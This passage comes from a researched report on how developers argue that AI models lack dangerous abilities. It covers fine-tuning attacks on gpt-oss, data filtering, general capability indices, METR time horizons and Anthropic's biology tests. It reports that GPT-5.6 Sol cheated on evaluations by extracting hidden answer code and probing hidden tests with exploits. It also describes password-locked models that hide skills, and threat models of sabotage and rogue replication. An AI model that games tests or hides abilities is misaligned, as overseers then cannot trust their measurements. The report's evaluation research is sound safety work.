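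Hacking scores barely changed, and the slight improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a sequence of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and using a scaffold that chose the best of several possible next steps, but neither added more than 4 percentage points. By extrapolation, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

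### The argument for releasing it

OpenAI compared these results with its own closed model o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. It also has a threshold called "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The argument for release can be set out in five premises:

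1. An attacker could not train gpt-oss to do much better than OpenAI did.
2. OpenAI's tests cover the skills that an attacker would need from the model.
3. The retrained model was no better overall than o3.
4. o3 was below High.
5. A model below High that adds little to existing open-weight models is acceptable to release.

The first premise has good support for attackers soon after the release. Few of them could match OpenAI's training methods, and several approaches to hacking all gave small gains. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their tools were basic and their training data limited, with no examples of previously undiscovered software flaws. They also did not put back the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Many of the hacking failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up early. Better scaffolds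 reduced failures like these in the InterCode-CTF experiments.

OpenAI's threat model also left out some people who might fine-tune the model. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the result for others to build on.

On the second premise, the score of zero on simulated networks is weaker evidence than it seems. Wallace and colleagues reasonably say that poor performance on these networks is a strong sign that a model lacks skills needed for autonomous attacks. But they trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, not on simulated networks, and Clymer and colleagues' standard argument requires the model to fail after training on the proxy task itself. The networks instead tested whether training on one kind of hacking carried over to another, which is less demanding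 than the test Clymer and colleagues require.

The third premise is closer to true for hacking than for biology. The hacking model scored below o3 on every test. The biology model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. Some scores had error margins of several points. It is fair to say the biology model was no better than o3, but these results don't show that it was clearly worse.

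The margin matters because o3 was itself close to OpenAI's High threshold, according to METR, which notes that o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests. OpenAI had already treated a later product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The threshold therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, but readers cannot tell how far gpt-oss was from it because OpenAI has not published its criteria. When METR asked for them, OpenAI first described a holistic judgement and later said that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, which it did not share.

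METR's review adds some assurance about the training but not about the threshold. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented, the exception being to publish clear criteria for the High threshold. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only what OpenAI could do in 14 business days, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

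The fifth premise is about marginal risk, or how much one more release adds to what attackers already have. On most biology tests, some existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before retraining. OpenAI did not retrain those other models, so it probably underestimated them, which strengthens its case that gpt-oss adds little risk. But every developer can make the same argument by comparing its model with the previous one. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could reach High this way, and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

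The study is good evidence for a narrow claim, that a capable attacker in 2025 would probably not have made gpt-oss much more capable than o3 already was in these two fields. It is much better evidence than a test of the released model would have been. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before open-weight release. It also says developers should consider other ways a model could be modified, such as merging it with another model or editing its parameters directly.

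### Harms that nobody trained for

Fine-tuning can show that a model fails at a task only if someone has chosen to train it on that task. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss in two of the three areas of risk it tracks. For the third, self-improvement, it relied instead on its judgement that the model was far from the High capability threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to change that. This judgement may well have been right.

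Training on some dangerous tasks might reveal an ability at others, as it often did in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, but testers cannot count on this. Testers trained Oak on two kinds of task without revealing its hidden skill in a third. A general model has far more skills than any team can train for one by one. For open-ended work such as planning research, there may also be no correct demonstration to train on and no reliable way to score the result.

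The evidence that fine-tuning works also comes mostly from abilities that researchers had put into a model and then locked. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that such an ability may be more "salient" than one hidden naturally. The locked model has also already been trained on the whole task, so it needs only a signal to do it again. A model that has learned the separate steps of an attack but has never combined them doesn't yet have the full ability, and one demonstration may not be enough to teach it.

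*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes a range from drawing out an ability to creating one. At one end, training makes a model's common good answers more reliable. Further along, it amplifies rare successes, and beyond that it needs search, interaction or new information to find behaviour the model would otherwise almost never produce. A password-locked ability belongs near the first end. Yuan and colleagues' combinations of string functions, which RL taught far better than imitation did, belong further along.

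An attacker may also find a training method that the testers did not try. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports that a model solved more competition mathematics problems, even when allowed many attempts, after RL with wrong drafts from a weaker model in its prompts. The result comes from one model in one subject, but if it holds more widely, a tester who used ordinary RL until the scores stopped rising would underestimate what the model could do after a different kind of training.

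## Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Fine-tuning can test whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer can also try to prevent the model from gaining that ability by removing the relevant documents before training begins. If this worked, a model could be good at almost everything else and still lack the knowledge to help with one kind of harm. Developers more often take a model that is already trained and train it further, either to refuse dangerous requests or to remove what it has learned ("unlearning"). The knowledge usually remains in the model after either method, and a short round of fine-tuning can make it accessible again.

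In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how strictly they filtered that text.

### Filtering out one subject

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere from about 15,000 scientific papers on hazardous topics. The final list had 6,178 terms, and any document containing at least two of them was flagged. The strictest filter deleted all flagged documents, which made up about 8% of those in the main phase of training. On a test set that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the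 flagged documents in the final phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts related to biological threats. Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all got the same questions right, nearly a third of the set, from the answer options alone. The researchers removed those questions and also made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

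| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strictest | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

General ability hardly changed, and nearly all of the apparent gain in the last row comes from one reading test. Scores for hazardous knowledge fell to about the level of guessing on one version of WMDP-Bio, but on the other the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

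O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered model scored lower only because it was less used to multiple-choice questions. They trained both the filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap remained.

All of these models are weak. The researchers stopped at a size and amount of training that brought the unfiltered model to just over 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. The experiment shows that filtering can remove knowledge without damaging a model's other abilities, but it can't show what a much more capable model would do with the same gap in its knowledge.

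### Teaching the subject back

O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers about hazardous topics. This ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards added after training. By contrast, a single demonstration often restored most of a password-locked model's hidden ability. Resistance to retraining is good evidence that the knowledge is missing rather than suppressed, as an inability argument requires.

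The filtered models also still lacked the hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit-breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. The researchers also tried to mislead the model by adding false documents about biological threats to the training data, but this often raised its scores on the hazard tests.

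They concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run more. They expect good training text to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. But that sum includes the tests, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the text alone.

A model trained on filtered data can still learn the missing subject if it is later given enough text about it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a model with 254 million parameters on the rest. The model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. When they also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, it needed 92 million, so removing the neighbouring subjects added little protection. A model that had learned biology and then undergone unlearning needed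 only 13 million.

### How well filtering scales

Anthropic's published results are more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. The filtered model scored 30.8% on hazardous questions, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing, so it kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Its general scores were not significantly lower.

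The classifier that did best on the team's artificial test documents slightly worsened the results when they added it to the real filter. A developer who judged a filter only by its score on labelled examples could be badly wrong about what the model had learned.

Removing individual words and phrases worked much better than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but were not noticeably worse at biology or other subjects.

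Davidson and colleagues found that some cheap enhancements are worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. A factor of 7,000 would leave plenty of room for such enhancements, while a factor of 30 might not. However, the factor measures how well a model predicts text without help, and one possible enhancement is giving the model a medical textbook. The factor also compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, whereas an inability argument depends on how much the filtered model knows. Filtered models still improve at medicine as they grow, only more slowly, so a large filtered model could know more than a small unfiltered one.

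Outsiders can rarely check what commercial developers have filtered. Stella Biderman, a senior researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could do this kind of work but are "incredibly secretive" about it. Some filters target problems other than dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

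### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering withholds dangerous knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers who need virology. A newer approach keeps the dangerous subject in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to parameters that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the basic method. In normal training, every document can adjust the whole network, but with gradient routing, a document labelled as virology adjusts only or mainly the parameters reserved for virology.

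Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model four such modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. The developer can switch each one on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the training data did. The researchers tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and larger models fell further behind an unfiltered one on the deleted subject.

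The modules did better than filtering when many labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data and compared each stripped model with a model trained normally on everything. After filtering, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as the normal model had when it was 85% of the way through training. With modules, the figure was 60%. Once a module begins to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology too. This matters because no filter catches everything, but a model at the 60% point still knows a lot about the removed subjects.

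The attack in this study was also mild. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect that more data or computation would partly restore knowledge of even a filtered subject. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any of its Claude models and may never use it. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

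It is harder to move knowledge after a model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) shifted hazardous biology knowledge into removable parts of a finished model and then deleted those parts. Between 30.5 and 36.6 points of the WMDP-Bio score remained in the rest of the model until a further clean-up. A developer relying on that clean-up would have to show that fine-tuning cannot undo it.

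### Supplying the missing information

Users can often restore missing knowledge without retraining the model, by putting it in the prompt or letting the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

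The researchers deliberately made the test easy by asking for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially after reading the abstract. It shows that a filtered model can look up an answer. They point out that a person with the same search tool could look it up too, so the model adds little. That argument is weaker if the model can also explain a difficult text or apply it to a new problem.

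A harmless test with the language Kalamang suggests that models can learn from reference material what was missing from their training data. Kalamang has virtually no presence on the web, so models learn almost nothing about it in training, much as if someone had filtered it out. Tanzer and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. As *Cartridges* (2025) describes it, the model receives a grammar book and 375 sentences with their English translations, and must then translate new sentences. A shortened version of the book, with a word list, is about 50,000 tokens long.

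Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given these materials, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from them. A tester would have found a real inability without the book, but that one book removed much of it. The model had already learned from other languages what a verb is and how to translate, so the book only had to supply what was specific to Kalamang.

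Researchers still use the test. *SIEVE* (2026) applies it to a method for training such material into a model's parameters, so the user would not have to supply the book each time.

According to Fortune, OpenAI said it had filtered the training data for its gpt-oss model to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Yet the version that OpenAI retrained with a web browser still beat the expert baseline on one biology test. The result doesn't show how much the filter achieved, because there was no unfiltered version for comparison.

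### Working out what the filter removed

A model might also reconstruct missing knowledge from what remains, sometimes because the filter missed small amounts of the material it was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which contained short French quotations, and that the model learned some basic French.

Image generators provide evidence of something closer to reconstructing the removed content. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained them on collections with no images labelled unsafe, and they still produced unsafe images. In one experiment the rate was 16.6%, and it rose to 25.3% after further training on only safe images. The paper argues that images the filter missed do not explain the result. A generator can presumably combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, much as GPT-4 combined skills in Skill-Mix.

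Precise scientific facts may be harder to reconstruct. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge that comes from a small set of documents but fails for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

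### Facts, procedures and practised skills

How far filtering supports an inability argument depends on whether the harm requires facts, procedures or practised skills.

The safety argument from filtering is strongest for arbitrary facts. A model that has never seen the Kalamang word for a particular tree cannot deduce it. But a single sentence can supply the word, so the argument holds only while the model has no search tool, no documents from users and no further training on the subject. Few commercial products meet those conditions. With an open-weight model, the developer would have to argue that attackers cannot find the fact, or that attackers who have the fact don't need the model.

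A reply in the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work points out that the developer of a closed model can watch for users who supply dangerous material, and that an attacker needs computation to feed a model millions of tokens of virology. Both are reasons to filter, but a case that relies on monitoring is no longer an inability argument.

Procedures are harder to remove, because a capable model may work them out from general principles. A model that has never read a bread recipe might derive a usable one from what it knows about yeast, flour and heat. To prevent that, the developer would also have to remove the underlying science, which would make the model less useful. In hacking, the underlying knowledge is ordinary programming, so filtering out published exploits might not prevent a model from learning to write its own. To argue that filtering leaves a model unable to carry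 out a procedure, the developer also has to show that the model reasons too poorly to reconstruct it, which requires a separate test for each new model.

Some skills need long practice, and reading about them is not enough. For a model, practice means training on many examples or attempts. Filtering can remove the examples, and a user cannot replace them with a paragraph in the prompt. The inability is therefore fairly secure if attackers can't retrain the model. If the parameters are public, it lasts only until someone gathers enough training material. It can also disappear without any attacker, if the developer trains the model on harmless tasks that exercise the same skill. (Physical laboratory skill is a separate matter, since the user has to supply it.)

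A model's general ability can also reduce a missing skill to missing facts. Because Gemini had already practised translation in other languages, it mostly lacked facts about Kalamang rather than the skill of translating, which seems to take years to acquire. O'Brien has since warned that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

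## Using a general score to argue that a model is too weak

O'Brien warns that general ability could substitute for the knowledge that a filter removed. A developer can also use the link between general ability and particular skills to argue that a model is safe. If breaking into a network, planning a biological attack and automating AI research all depend on the same broad competence, a model with too little of it can do none of them. One low general score would then support an inability argument about every harm.

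This would avoid the hardest parts of the standard argument. The red team would not have to list every harmful strategy, because a strategy that nobody had thought of would need the same competence. It also would not have to test combinations of skills one by one. People already reason this way about very weak models, and it is sensible to conclude without a hacking test that GPT-2 cannot take over a company network.

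### One factor behind many tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor explains this. Researchers have found the same pattern in language models. They usually look for it with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If that sum accounts for most of the variation, it can summarize a model's many scores in a single number.

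Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 openly published models on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. They then used a few such components, written S, to predict a model's error rate E on harder tasks:

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β·S + α,

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β and α are constants for each task. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. An inability argument from general scores needs forecasts of this kind, from simple tests to a complicated task. But the best predictor of agent performance was programming ability, so the general component was not enough by itself.

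The main current measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which they applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because the method estimates capabilities and difficulties together, it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The published index rescales capability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

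The method predicts some results well. Ho and colleagues compared C with METR's 50% time horizon, which is like AISI's 80% horizon but uses a 50% success rate. C accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%, so the general score usually predicted performance on long tasks better than a single benchmark did.

Newer studies also find a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

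### Hazardous knowledge and the general score

Those benchmarks measure ordinary abilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether hazardous knowledge follows the same pattern. They computed a general score for 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks and compared it with results on WMDP, the set of questions that O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filters. The general score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with hazardous knowledge in biology, 0.81 in chemistry and 0.86 in cybersecurity. (The paper reports these figures as negative because it scores ignorance as safety.)

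The hazard tests correlated with the general score about as strongly as the 12 benchmarks that define it did. The general component accounted for 71% of the variation in those benchmarks, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.84 between each benchmark and the component.

A correlation of 0.88 still leaves room for exceptions. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a model's general score is one standard deviation below average. Its expected score on hazardous biology is 0.88 standard deviations below average, but individual models would vary around that with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. About 3 or 4 such models in 100 would score above average on hazardous biology. To allow for this, a developer would have to require a much lower general score before concluding that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

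### Why the scores move together

Part of the correlation comes from comparing very different models. Reading ability and running speed rise together among schoolchildren of all ages because older children are better at both, but within a group of ten-year-olds, a child's reading ability is little help in guessing how fast she runs. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own figures. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A developer needs to know how closely abilities go together among models of similar strength, where the correlation may be much lower.

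Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a hint of this. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when developers began to sell models trained to reason at length. With so few models, the decline may be due to chance.

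Whether a low general score reliably indicates that a model's dangerous skills are weak depends on why benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer can only improve everything together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that are good at many things and developers work on each of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a low general score would be reliable evidence of weak dangerous skills only in the deep one. In the contingent world, someone could train a model in a single dangerous skill without raising its general score.

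Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world. After the general component, the next largest pattern in its data distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fit this pattern best were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's interest in programming agents. The pattern was only borderline significant.

Experiments that change a model's training are better evidence than correlations, and several support the contingent view. O'Brien and colleagues' filters lowered scores on hazardous biology while general scores stayed about the same. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss on biology and hacking separately, the model's biology scores rose substantially, but its hacking scores barely changed. However, Yuan and colleagues found that training a model to combine string functions also improved its performance on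 number puzzles, so some training does carry over. Facts seem to be more separable than the ability to use them together.

Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the factor disappeared and the fit to the data improved. If that is right, a low general score may mean little more than that the model is small. Small size is some evidence of weakness, but small models improve with better training data and fine-tuning, as the s1 experiment showed.

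### METR's case for GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how testers use broad measures in practice. According to OpenAI's system card, METR considered three threats: that GPT-5 might make AI researchers more than ten times faster, that it might mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, and that it might be capable of "rogue replication". Rogue replication means acquiring the resources to run independently of people and evading attempts to shut it down. METR tentatively concluded that all three threats were unlikely.

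Its main evidence was the time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt them. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and reads the horizon from that curve. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The horizon for OpenAI's earlier model o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes.

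METR's conclusions also covered future models, provided that the next improvement was no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. That would allow the time horizon to grow another 1.5-fold, to about 3 hours 20 minutes. This margin is needed because a developer uses a model internally before releasing it, and thieves may steal it during that time. METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed.

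In a follow-up report in November 2025 on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explained why such horizons are too short. Checking and correcting a model's code probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require a model that did nearly all the engineering with very little supervision. A model that tried to replicate would need to be much more reliable than current agents to keep its resources while police and fraud investigators looked for it. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either threat.

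METR chose the 20-hour limit by extrapolating from Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates for OpenAI's models, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR rounded up to 20 hours to allow for other ways of doing the calculation. It said it could not rule out a break in the trend.

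The report also checked whether poor elicitation could have made the model look weaker than it was. Each attempt had up to 32 million tokens, and the gains beyond 5 million were modest, though AISI has since found much larger effects of token budget on hacking horizons. OpenAI's scaffold did worse than METR's, with a horizon of less than an hour. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. When METR also counted cheating as success, it rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, still far below 20 hours.

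METR relied on statements from OpenAI for part of the case and did not verify them. For instance, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

A model can sometimes complete tasks longer than its 50% horizon. Codex-Max completed 30-minute tasks about 80% of the time. If METR's type of curve passes through that point and the 50% horizon, the model has about a one-in-six chance of completing a 20-hour task. The model and an earlier version of it failed all ten attempts at two projects longer than that, but ten failures would be unsurprising even if each attempt had a one-in-six chance of success. That success rate would matter a great deal for an attack that has to succeed only once, but it matters little for automating research, where a worker who fails five times in six needs constant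 supervision. METR did not assess misuse in this report, and its argument would not apply to misuse.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, the horizon was no longer a usable measure for OpenAI's latest model. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its scaffold. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

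| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 2.7 hours (1.3 to 5.8) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discarded | not reported | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | about 3.8 hours | over 270 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate Sol. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, just as a model that runs out of tokens might have succeeded with more. Counting cheating as success may overestimate Sol, because finding the answer to a research problem in a hidden file is not research, though it does show some skill at breaking into systems, which is relevant to other dangers. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

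METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Two of them exceed the 20 hours that METR had called insufficient for its threat models, and so does the upper end of the interval for the third, so METR could no longer use the argument it had made in November. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which is above High.

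That judgement rested on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led METR to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* similarly places Sol's 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The argument also requires that the best existing models cannot fully automate AI research, and experience of using them is good evidence that they can't.

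This is a reasonable way to reach a best guess, because one test suite can go badly wrong and a general score drawn from many tests is harder to distort. But it gives weaker support to a safety case. METR's post does not give the scores, so readers cannot check how close Sol came to the other models or which skills the benchmarks covered. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on the trend. Testers examine a new model partly to find out whether it has departed from the trend, so they cannot assume that it hasn't. Mythos Preview had recently departed from it on Epoch AI's hacking index.

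### All the limits loosen together

A general score can support many inability arguments only while it stays low. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year. Under their formula relating capability to METR's horizon, this means the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year. GPT-5's horizon was about a ninth of 20 hours, so at that rate the best models would reach 20 hours in about 13 months. The measured horizon of OpenAI's models rose about fivefold in less than eleven months, from GPT-5 to Sol, even counting all of Sol's cheating as failure.

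A developer with separate tests for each danger might lose its inability argument for hacking but keep the one for biology, while a developer who relies on a general score could lose both at once. Similarly, if a poor harness or a small token budget makes the general score too low, every limit the developer derives from it is also too low.

The method may also make dangerous tasks look harder than they are. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Like Krajewski and colleagues' formula, the method has little useful data for tasks that almost every model fails.

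### Strengths that an average hides

An average can hide large differences between fields. A model that scores 20% in four fields and 90% in a fifth has the same average, 34%, as one that scores 34% in all five. Epoch AI says that specialised models may score low on its general index and still be very capable in their own field. It therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, and a model can score several points higher on one of them than on the general index.

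Progress between models is also uneven. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, although it has not yet published the supporting study. This unevenness helps a developer's inability argument when a new model is unexpectedly weak at a dangerous task. But it also means that an older or generally weaker model may be better than the newest one at some dangerous task, so a developer who used general scores to choose which model to test could test the wrong one.

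OpenAI found a case like this when it released GPT-5. The full model beat its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, on several tests of AI research, but the smaller model did noticeably better in OpenAI's simulated network attacks. Without help, GPT-5 mini completed one of the five scenarios in 2 of 30 attempts and the full model completed none, a difference that could easily be chance. With hints, however, GPT-5 mini completed that scenario consistently and was the first OpenAI model to complete a harder one, an attack on an online shop. OpenAI thinks this is likely because the full model typically worked on the problem for less time. If so, the full model may have had the skill but stopped too early to show it, as Opus 4.7 often did on ExploitGym.

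## Biology: high test scores and a laboratory trial

A low score may understate what a model can do, but in biology the difficulty for developers is interpreting high scores. Models now match experts on many written tests, and it is unclear how well those scores predict a model's usefulness in a laboratory.

In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR said developers used to justify releases by pointing to low test scores. But models soon scored well on biology tests. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory work, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control dangerous models, predicted that inability arguments would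 "fail over the next year".

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic still made an inability argument for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company judged the model "sufficiently far below" the level at which it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025, Anthropic could not make the same judgment about its next major model, Claude Opus 4, so it released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. These include more than 100 security controls, mainly against theft of the model's parameters, and software that blocks dangerous exchanges about biological weapons.

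Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without concluding that the model was dangerous. Its policy requires them unless Anthropic has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold, so doubt was enough to require them.

The system card for the model distinguishes "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. If a model fails a rule-out test, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability, as with the proxy tasks in the standard inability argument. Passing one does not show that the model has the ability. A rule-in test could show that, but it is much harder to run and typically requires a trial with people. These were some of the results:

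| Test | Anthropic's limits | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, gain over internet alone | up to 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task, best of five attempts | the same | 63.5% | 72% |
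| Weapons questions answered better than experts | concern above 80% of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The gain was within the acceptable range, and every participant made critical errors, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to the limit. This was sensible with such small groups, because if the internet group had averaged 22%, the same Opus 4 score would have been over the limit.

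The trial also could not have shown a model to be dangerous by the fivefold standard, although a low gain could help to clear one. The internet group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have been only a fourfold gain.

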